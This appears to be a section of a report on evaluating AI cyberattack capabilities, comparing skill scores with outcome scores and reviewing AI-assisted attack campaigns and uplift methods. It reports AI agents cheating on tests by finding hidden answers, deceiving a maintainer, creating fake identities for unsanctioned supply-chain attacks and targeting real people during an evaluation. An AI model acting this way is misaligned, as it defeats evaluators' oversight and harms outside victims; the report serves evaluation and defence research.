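*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a real flaw and asks it to gain the ability to run code where it isn't authorized to. An agent that manages this can retrieve a flag, but the researchers count the run as a success only if a second AI agent, acting as a judge, confirms that the first one used the given flaw. They therefore have separate figures for how often agents reached the outcome at all and how often they reached it by the intended route, and the two differ widely.

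| Model | Flags captured | Through the given flaw | Through another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on the official score but by only 8% on flags. GLM-5.1 trails Opus 4.7 on the official score but leads it on flags. The official score leaves out more than half of Opus 4.6's break-ins.

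The agents usually switched routes because they noticed a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit or more powerful. Less often, an agent concluded that the given flaw was unexploitable and looked for an entirely different one. Wang and colleagues call this "an important capability signal in its own right", but still use the stricter measure as their main score. Real software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the one being tested, and a model may already know about flaws in old versions.

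That is also a reason not to treat every extra flag as a sign of danger. A company that keeps its software up to date may have fixed the easier flaws, and the researchers ran these tests with standard defences turned off. But the judge also rejects agents that copy a known public exploit, which many real attackers would do. The agents changed their target more than the skill they used. They still had to exploit something, so the results don't show that a model incapable of writing exploits could have captured the flags.

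Shortcuts can also make a score unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

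In the examples METR describes, the model found hidden tests or expected answers, so the highest figure isn't a better measure of what the model could do to a real target. Discarding the runs didn't solve the problem either, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Discarding runs is usually the worst choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent tries 20 times to break into a server. It succeeds by the intended route 8 times and fails 7 times. In the other 5 attempts, it leaves the intended route, breaking in through a different flaw three times and looking up the answer twice.

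| How the evaluator treats the 5 unintended solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts all 5 as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Discards all 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Counts all 5 as successes | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Counts only the 3 real break-ins as successes | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The 40% is a cautious measure of the tested skill, and the 55% is a better measure of how often the agent can cause the harm. The 53% doesn't measure the harm, and it would be a fair estimate of the skill only if the agent would have succeeded as often in the discarded runs as in the rest, which is doubtful if agents tend to leave the intended route when they are stuck. Even the 55% could be too low, because the agent might have broken in during the other two runs if it hadn't found the answer.

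Evaluators can publish figures for both skill and outcome and describe the unintended routes, which needn't require many extra runs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which AI reviewers can attach an "unintended solution" flag to a run. A person could then judge whether each flagged route would work outside the test. In an audit of 58 ExploitGym runs, one AI judge agreed with human experts every time about whether the agent had used the given flaw, and another agreed 56 times. Deciding whether a route is realistic is harder to automate, because it depends on how real targets differ from the test.

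Neither figure would include the AISI agent's day-and-a-half attempt to deceive the maintainer, because it failed and had no connection to the flag. Evaluators therefore also need to record serious failed attempts, without treating them as equivalent to successes. In its tests, CAISI found that attempts at unintended solutions were much more common than successful ones. Many were harmless and had no real chance of working, such as guessing a flag from words in the question. A count of all attempts would give those guesses the same weight as the attempted deception.

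The rules given to the agent also limit what a test can show. If the prompt forbids every route but one, an obedient model won't look for another, so its score will fairly measure the skill, but a criminal using the same model wouldn't impose that rule. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits agents in cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. These restrictions stop agents from looking up answers but, as in Zero Energy, they also rule out hiring or deceiving people.

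## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Criminals can take any route that works, so reports of real attacks show which routes they choose. These reports also let us ask whether a test of a single skill would have predicted the result.

### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, one person or a small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving a network. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, reported in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that the attacker spoke Russian, probably wanted money and had low-to-medium technical skill.

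The attacker searched the internet for FortiGate devices with exposed management pages and tried common passwords on them, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. This worked where the owner had chosen a weak password and required no second login check.

The attacker used AI at every stage, with at least two commercial services, one mainly for writing tools and planning attacks and the other for extra help inside particular networks. In one case, they gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. The firewalls' settings contained passwords for the networks behind them. At several organisations, the attacker copied the full database of login details. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack, but AWS reported no ransomware.

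A test of exploit writing would have missed this campaign. AWS found that the attacker couldn't compile or debug exploits even with AI help, and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. This attacker would probably have failed both sets of challenges in the 2024 safety case template, and a developer could have concluded that the model gave such people no dangerous help. (The template's example concerned critical infrastructure, whereas this attacker took whatever victims turned up.)

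AI supplied mostly ordinary programming skill, such as writing scripts to scan networks and sort stolen settings. A coding test would have measured that skill, but a good score wouldn't have raised concern because every leading model can write such scripts.

Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, concluded that AI makes attackers more efficient but doesn't replace exploit skill. That is true of this attacker, but the attacker didn't need exploit skill because the victims had weak passwords.

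### One chosen target or any target

When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one, which isn't an option for someone who needs to get into one particular company.

Suppose an attacker can reach 30,000 devices, and 2% have weak passwords (both numbers are invented). The attacker gets into 600 of them. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company has a 2% chance, and if that company's password is strong, trying the same method again won't help. The formula for many independent targets therefore doesn't apply to repeated attempts on the same company.

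Suppose the attacker learns to write an exploit that works on another 10% of the devices. The attacker already had 600 victims without the exploit and now has 3,600, so skill still affects how much damage a mass attacker can do. For an attacker targeting one particular company with a strong password, the exploit raises the chance of success from zero to about 10%. A low exploit score is therefore fairly reassuring about a particular well-protected company, but other companies could still fall victim.

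In many of the attacks that governments worry about, the attacker would settle for any hospital or any power company. If a country has 200 hospitals and 2% have weak passwords, an attacker can expect to get into about four. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

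Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose results differed greatly between targets they had chosen and targets they hadn't. They stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one company and demanded at least $1.5 million. They later stole access keys from a company that supplies AI services, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. They tried more than a dozen ways to get access to the model, and all of them failed.

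Substitution can also work against chosen targets if the attacker has enough resources. The same report describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that wanted information from Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, rather than attacking only the targets' offices, and used that access to reach hotel guests' phones and laptops. The FortiGate attacker lacked the planning, custom software and knowledge of the targets that this required. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), the computer scientist Craig Costello similarly says that states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI mainly saves smaller criminals the cost of specialists.

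### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

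The attackers built a system that assigned tasks to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected them to hacking tools. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

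The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the agent did, not how much that work mattered to the result. A person who spends five minutes picking the right target may contribute more than an agent that spends an afternoon scanning networks.

Nearly all the tools were public, such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers mainly wrote code to connect these tools to Claude, much as Incalmo connects a model to ready-made attack programs. A test of whether Claude could write such tools would have had little bearing on most of the campaign. An exploit test would have been more relevant, because in Anthropic's example of an intrusion, Claude found a flaw and wrote a custom attack for it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the successful intrusions began this way.

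Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. This weakness would have lowered its score in a test without people. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down, and Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But checking whether a password works is quick, so a few minutes of human attention could make up for a serious fault in the model.

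That obstacle seems to be shrinking. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts found in autumn 2026. The system watches for security updates to popular software, works out which flaw each update fixes, then writes an exploit and runs it, with no person involved in the intrusion. People still had to build the system and start it.

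### The sceptics' case

Many security professionals were unimpressed by the GTG-1002 report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations would need to check whether the same group had attacked them. A researcher quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, complained that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". According to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

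MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack methods, has since listed the techniques used in the campaign. Its entries rest on Anthropic's own report, so they don't independently confirm the account, though they suggest that MITRE's analysts found it credible.

Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published such models, so LeCun wasn't neutral either. A company that sells AI may also gain from a report that makes its model look powerful. By the time of the September 2026 report, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, as WDBO, an American radio station, noted. But admitting that spies had used Claude against government agencies must have had some commercial downside.

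Murray also objected that the campaign wasn't surprising, because Claude Code is good at programming and many steps of an intrusion resemble programming. That seems right, and it supports the case for capability substitution, because it means that an AI model can contribute to an attack through skills that people don't usually think of as dangerous. Murray's other objection was that the campaign mostly failed. If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets. That would be a poor result for an attacker who needed to get into one particular target, but a spy agency might be pleased to get into three major companies or ministries.

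The most important objection is that GTG-1002, which Anthropic describes as well resourced and professionally coordinated, could probably have carried out some of these intrusions without AI. The campaign therefore shows that AI can save skilled attackers a great deal of work, but not that it can turn unskilled people into capable spies. The FortiGate campaign is better evidence about unskilled attackers, though its victims were much easier to break into.

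Later reports answer some of the doubts about whether attackers use AI agents in this way. AWS published addresses used in the FortiGate campaign. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers findings by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky about hackers using ready-made AI attack platforms called ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. In December, Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet provider in which the intruders planted hidden access programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The reports show that attacks of the general kind Anthropic described in its account of GTG-1002 happen, though they don't prove that account accurate in every detail. The reports also show that real attackers find and use the kind of toolkit that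 researchers had to give the models in the Incalmo experiments.

### Stolen passwords in later attacks

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cyberattacks in it depended on an entirely new technique. The company says the attackers used familiar methods (stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices) and that AI mainly made the labour cheaper.

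The case closest to the FortiGate campaign involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, too many to search by hand, and used software to search them for passwords and access keys that the developers had left inside. This person used these keys, together with others stolen from programmers' accounts, to break into the systems of most of their confirmed victims. In another intrusion, the criminals went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

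One affiliate did use exploit skill to get into a software company, through a flaw in a web application. But a model bad at writing exploits could still have helped with much of the other work, such as understanding an unfamiliar system and copying its data.

### Attacks that depended on exploits

Other attackers did use AI to write exploits, and a test of that skill would have been much more informative about them.

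The clearest example began on 31 August 2026, four days after the makers of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, announced two security flaws. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that an attacker who probably speaks Russian had used AI agents to build exploits for both flaws and test them on a practice network. The attacker started with an empty workspace and compromised the first real victim in just under four hours. Hundreds of agents then attacked other PaperCut servers and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total, the attacker compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

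Like the FortiGate campaign, this one was broad but mostly shallow. GreyNoise recorded how far the attacker got.

| Stage reached | Victims |
|---|---|
| Ran code on the PaperCut server | 440 |
| Collected login details | 280 |
| Collected secrets from the system or the wider network | 147 |
| Gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 |

The low number in the last row isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, because the attacker hadn't yet followed up on every victim. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes.

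Persistence also contributed. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files the security company found on the attacker's server after stopping one of the attacks. The software could work on 200 targets at once and return to unfinished ones up to 100 times. After one round, it sorted 291 failures by cause so that the next attempts could fix what had gone wrong. Blackpoint concluded that AI mainly reduced the human effort involved and that the exploit technique wasn't new.

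An attacker without exploit skill might have managed something similar by waiting for someone else to publish an exploit. But waiting gives the victims time to install the update, and published exploits often don't work. Otto reports that after two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them failed. So a substitute that arrives a week late may be much less dangerous than the skill it replaces.

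Anthropic's September report includes two more examples of exploit writing. In the first, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude look for flaws around the clock. They found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and their work on network devices produced more than a dozen other possible flaws in one month. Although the group could find new flaws, it also got into networks through weak or stolen passwords. In the second example, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites, but the activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, so other routes may have mattered more than the exploit.

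Skill at writing exploits isn't always enough, either. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who, Google believes, used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a tool for managing computers. The exploit got past the second login check but still required a valid username and password, so a perfect score for exploit writing would have overstated what the criminals could do without stolen passwords. They planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google's discovery may have stopped them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in setting up the exploit probably got in the way too.

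These cases limit how far the FortiGate pattern applies. Attackers may not need exploit skill when passwords are weak, but a company that fixes its passwords is still vulnerable to attackers who have that skill, and AI now gives it to some people who probably lacked it before. Evaluators therefore still have good reason to test exploit writing, because a high score is a warning about attacks like the one on PaperCut. But a low score is not much evidence about the risk of attacks like the one on FortiGate devices.

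### What case reports cannot show

None of these reports compares the attackers with similar people who had no AI. AWS judged that the FortiGate campaign would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is an informed opinion, but criminals were scanning the internet for weak passwords long before language models existed, and an ordinary script can try a list of common passwords. AI may have made more difference once the attacker was inside a network and didn't know what to do next. Anthropic tries to assess uplift in its cases from the speed, scale and depth of each attack, but it can't observe what the same person would have done without Claude.

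Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with monthly averages of about 11 earlier that year and eight in 2025. AI could explain much of this rise, but so could better detection or an unusually busy month. The count also includes flaws that people found without AI.

The record includes only detected campaigns, and careless attackers are easier to detect. Investigators learned so much about the FortiGate and PaperCut campaigns because both attackers had left their files on servers that anyone could read. Suppose investigators detect 40 of 100 careless attackers but only 4 of 100 careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up 91% of those recorded, although the two groups are the same size. If careful attackers also tend to be better at writing exploits, the record will make exploit skill look less important than it is.

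It can also be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Google inferred that the login exploit was made with AI from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. An attacker who tidied up the code would have left fewer clues. A Google expert quoted in Insurance Business' *Google warns* called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and thought other such exploits were probably in use.

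Other biases make AI look more dangerous. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and says they aren't typical of misuse. Threat reports rarely include people who ask a chatbot for help with an attack and make no progress. Anthropic also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. Its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, didn't appear in any of the cyberattacks it described. This could mean their safeguards work, or that the attackers who get past them are better at hiding.

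One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a certain kind of attack requires exploit skill. Estimating how likely the next attempt is to succeed requires counting failures as well as successes. AWS reported more than 600 compromised firewalls, but not how many the attacker had tried. The success rate would be about one in ten if the attacker tried 6,000 firewalls, but about one in ten thousand if the attacker tried 6 million.

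## How to measure outcomes instead of skills

Reports of real attacks seldom count the failures, and they can't show what the attackers would have managed without AI. A controlled test can do both, but to capture substitution it has to score whether the attacker reached a defined harmful result by any route.

### What a model adds to a person

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that developers measure "harmful capability uplift", or how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. They object that red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually stops when the harmful text appears, without testing whether a person could use the text or could have found the same information on the web.

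Their design has three conditions. Some people do the task with the tools they would normally have, other people do it with the model as well, and the model also does it alone. If H is the success rate of people without the model, AI the rate of the model alone and HAI the rate of people using the model, then

- uplift: U = HAI / H
- synergy: S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Testing the model alone shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. On the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone did nearly twice as well as novices with AI, and S was only about 0.5. A developer who tested only people using AI would have underestimated what the model could do as an agent.

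The ratio U is easy to understand but can mislead when success is rare. It equals 5 whether a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 15% to 75%. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But if 20 people all fail without the model, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and a single success among people using the model would make U infinite. Evaluators should therefore also report the difference between the two success rates in percentage points, with its margin of error.

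Missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They also say that a statistically insignificant result isn't evidence of safety. To claim safety, a developer should show that the uplift is reliably below a limit set in advance. The choice of limit matters. In the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, the confidence interval for the uplift ratio ended at 2.62, so the trial could rule out a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one. The fivefold limit that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example is lenient, because in that trial it would have allowed a model to raise the success rate from 6.6% to almost 33%.

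Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need safe tasks that predict performance on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by a set of features, calculating how similar the tasks are, and checking that results on a safe task predict results on similar ones. They suggest that the safe task should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on the others. That minimum would leave three quarters unexplained, and nobody can check whether results on the safe tasks predict performance on the dangerous one.

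Large trials also take months. To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. This would save a lot of time, but the benchmarks are mostly skill tests, so the prediction would miss the same things they do. If a new model is much better at deceiving people and none of the benchmarks measures deception, the predicted uplift won't change. There is also little data to fit the regression to, because a $1.9 million trial measures uplift for only one generation of models.

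### How far an attacker still has to go

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, an intern at the think tank CSIS, describes danger as an actor's distance from being able to cause a particular harm. The point at which that harm becomes feasible for the actor is a "gate". Everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, materials, staff and expertise, is a "ladder". A model can supply some of what the actor lacks, and the evaluator's job is to work out how much closer that brings the actor to the gate.

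The answer can differ greatly between actors. In August 2026, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS points out that this required expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. The models would therefore help a well-equipped laboratory much more than a novice, who would still lack the expertise and laboratory.

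For each test, CSIS recommends stating the harm, the actor, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the human help and physical constraints that remain. Evaluators should also measure changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment, and ask whether the same capability helps defenders. These requirements prevent the common mistake of treating progress on one step as proof that the model makes the harm achievable. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. But a feasible plan doesn't show that they could carry it out, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work.

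A weakness of the ladder picture is that it suggests a single sequence of steps. The FortiGate attacker couldn't write exploits and didn't need to. An evaluator who considers only one sequence and stops at a missing step makes the same error as one who relies on a skill test. "Distance" also needs a unit, and success rates with and without the model are a reasonable choice.

### Estimating the cost and risk of whole attacks

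Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) measures AI's effect on the cost of an attack. The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to derive seven typical attack chains, the sequences of stages from choosing a target to doing the damage. They then looked for the stages that have traditionally made attacks expensive and chose tests of whether AI could make those stages cheaper.

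Substitution complicates this calculation. In an invented example, an attacker spends $500 to find a target, $20,000 to develop an exploit and $1,500 to move through the network and copy the data. A model that halves the cost of the exploit saves the attacker $10,000 out of $22,000 if there is no other way in. If the attacker can buy a stolen password for $300, however, the cheapest attack costs $2,300 and the model's exploit skill saves nothing. A model that halves the cost of the last stage would still save $750, about a third of the new total. The cost of the cheapest complete route is therefore the figure to watch, because savings on any other route don't help the attacker unless they make that route the cheapest.

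*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, uses nine risk models to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm each successful attack does. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, make these estimates from benchmark scores, and a simulation combines the uncertainty in these estimates.

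Counting successful attacks captures effects that a success rate misses. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers from 100 to 200, triples each attacker's attempts from 10 to 30, and raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 2% to 3%. The number of successful attacks rises ninefold, from 20 to 180, but a test that measured only the chance of success would show a 50% increase.

The weak point is again the use of benchmark scores. The experts have to guess a criminal's chance of success from a model's score on a set of security challenges, and they could underestimate that chance if the model is poor at those challenges but good at deception. Measured outcomes could replace this guess. The number of attackers and how often they attack would still have to come from crime data and judgement, since no test of a model can measure them.

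### A procedure for testing outcomes

An evaluator could combine these proposals as follows.

1. Define the outcome, the actor, the budget and the targets.
2. Map the possible routes, and ask outsiders to add to the map.
3. Test most thoroughly any step that every route seems to need.
4. Give the agent the goal in a closed replica of the target, and let it take any route.
5. Record the route behind each success, along with serious failed attempts.
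6. Report the success rate at each level of spending.
7. Repeat the test with the same actor but without the model.
8. Repeat everything when the available tools change.

The outcome should be a state that the evaluator can check, such as the agent having a copy of a certain file. The evaluator also has to define in advance how much counts as success. In the Incalmo tests, for example, the attacker captured at least one critical asset far more often than it captured all of them. Similarly, the evaluator has to decide whether the actor wants one particular company or would be satisfied with any of a thousand.

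AISI has based some misuse tests on whole scenarios, measuring how text-based models can assist in three complex cases of fraud and cybercrime. The procedure above would extend these tests to agents that do the work themselves.

Evaluators can use steps 3 and 4 to check each other. If an agent reliably fails at a shared step, that limits its chance of success. But if it reaches the goal in the replica without taking that step, the evaluator's map was wrong.

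The test in step 4 requires the evaluator to define only the goal, so nobody has to list every route to it, which may be impossible. AISI built its Zero Energy range without planting a route, and two models found their own in every completed run. However, the replica contains only what its designers put in. If it has no telephones, no agent can succeed by phoning the help desk. Although a success proves that the agent can reach the goal under those conditions, a failure could just mean that the designers left out the route that would have worked. Evaluators should therefore list the routes that the replica excludes when they publish the score.

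"Without the model" in step 7 can mean with no AI at all or with the best model already available. Comparing the actor against the first baseline shows how much AI contributes in total. Comparing against the second shows how much releasing the new model would add, which is what the developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

Step 8 applies to restricted tools as well as public ones. In October 2026, AISI described a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can rebuild a tool, limiting access to the original offers less protection, and a test run without the tool is out of date.

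### An invented example with 100 runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would let a criminal with little technical skill steal a company's customer database. Volunteers play the criminal. Each has a week, $50 and a fresh copy of the company's network, with simulated staff. The evaluator has planted a flaw in the web server and expects successful agents to exploit it. The volunteers use the model as an agent in 100 runs, and in another 100, similar volunteers have the same budget and ready-made tools but not the model.

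| Route to the database | Successes with the model | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the planted flaw | 4 | 0 |
| Using a stolen password | 11 | 8 |
| Deceiving simulated staff | 6 | 1 |
| Any route | 21 | 9 |

An evaluator who counts only the intended exploit gives the model a skill score of 4%. Counting thefts by any method gives an outcome score of 21%, so the skill score misses 17 of every 21 thefts. But 21% overstates what the model adds, because the criminal succeeds 9% of the time without it. The uplift is 12 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is 2.3 times the rate without it.

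Recording the routes is useful because the company and the model's developer need different columns of the table. The company should worry most about stolen passwords, which account for over half the thefts. But the model adds only three successes by that route and five by deceiving staff, so a developer choosing safeguards might start with deception. These numbers are small enough that their order could be due to chance.

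Even the total is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 22 points for the uplift and 1.1 to 4.8 for the ratio. The evaluator would need about 225 volunteers in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

The 4% is also a poor measure of skill. A run ends when the database is gone, so an agent that finds a password in the first hour never tries the web server. To measure exploit skill, the evaluator would have to close the other routes and run the test again. If the agent then succeeded in 10 runs out of 100, its skill score would be 10%, but adding the extra six successes to the 21 would be wrong, since some of those agents had already got in another way.

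The evaluator can also break the result down by spending. If 12 of the 21 successes cost less than $10, five cost between $10 and $25, and four cost between $25 and $50, the capability curve rises from 12% at $10 to 17% at $25 and 21% at $50. The curve is still rising at $50, so 21% probably underestimates the success rate for a criminal with $500.

### Cost and time

Tests like this are expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Recruiting several hundred volunteers and paying them for a week costs far more than running the agents, which costs a few hundred dollars per run even on Zero Energy.

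Time may be harder to find than money. Irregular's evaluations typically take about 48 to 72 hours from start to finish, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy once. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but they would have little time left to read the logs, work out which routes the agents took and repeat any runs that went wrong. They would not have time to test a human comparison group.

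Evaluators can reduce testing by using the results from the group without the model for several models. That group has to repeat the test only when other tools or defences change. AISI has also published optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

### The defences in the replica

The outcome score depends heavily on the network's defences, which the evaluator chooses. If the invented company had required a second login check, most of the 11 successes with stolen passwords might not have happened. The evaluator can't subtract them and report 10%, because some of those agents would have found another way in. To find the new score, the evaluator has to change the defence and repeat the runs.

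One solution is to build several versions of the network and report a score for each. Suppose the agent succeeds 45% of the time against weak defences (30% of companies), 21% against typical ones (50%) and 3% against strong ones (20%). Its average success rate is about 25%. That average applies to a criminal who uses the agent to attack companies at random, but one who can recognise weak defences from outside would choose those companies and succeed 45% of the time. A criminal set on a single well-protected company would have a 3% chance of success.

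Skill test scores also depend on defences, but this is easier to overlook because designers usually keep the same standard target, which makes scores comparable from year to year. If designers of an outcome test update its defences to match those of real companies, its scores are no longer comparable in this way, so they should also keep one old version unchanged to measure trends.

The replica's results may also not carry over to real networks. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as those they tested, but consider it unclear how much a capability shown in one context carries over to another. Copying the networks of several real companies, with their permission, would give evaluators a better basis for predictions about real networks than one carefully designed imaginary company.

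### Simulated people

Six of the thefts in the example depended on deceiving simulated staff. A language model playing an employee might be more gullible or more suspicious than a real one, and it won't mention a strange email to a colleague, as a real employee might. If the simulated staff were too gullible, the true outcome score could be as low as 15%, so it would be honest to report a range from 15% to 21%. If they were too suspicious, the true score could be above 21%.

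Evaluators could calibrate the simulation by sending the same messages to simulated staff and to real staff in ordinary phishing training, then adjusting the simulation until the click rates matched. This would help with single emails, but it wouldn't show whether the simulated staff respond realistically to a week of messages from someone pretending to be a new colleague.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, faced a similar problem when they tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. All the agents' tools were imitations, so an agent could appear to send money without sending any. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test less realistic, but it avoided unexpected real-world effects. Some of the original tests used a language model to imitate the tools, which was flexible but gave different results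 each time. The team replaced the model with handwritten tools to make the comparison between languages fair. Simulated staff involve the same choice. A scripted employee behaves the same way in every run but can't respond sensibly to a lie the scriptwriter didn't expect.

Fully simulated tests are better for finding out what an agent will try. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated everything the agent encountered, so nothing it did reached a real person. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, and it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But the model running the simulation also determines whether the deception works, so a success rate from such a test would depend on the simulator as much as on the agent.

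### Safety and realism pull apart

Realistic tests can harm outsiders. AISI gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and in July 2026 some agents used that access to target real people. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had completed a first phase of security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing.

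AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tasks and their environments. It had already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges. Internet access used to be the default, and staff now have to justify it for each test.

Tests like this one need live monitoring. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the security team didn't notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A monitor designed to watch the test itself might have caught the activity three days earlier.

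But the internet controls also remove routes, such as hiring someone or looking up a company's employees, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. AISI says it aims to constrain its evaluations appropriately while keeping the realism they need. Irregular considers controlled internet access "at times critical" for realistic tests, even though it may let models get past the intended boundaries.

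Evaluators can restore some of the missing routes in the replica. They could include a copy of public software libraries, a search engine for saved web pages, and an imitation hiring website with volunteer workers and fake money. An agent could then delegate and deceive without contacting anyone outside the test. This covers only the routes that evaluators think of, while an agent with open access could also find routes they missed.

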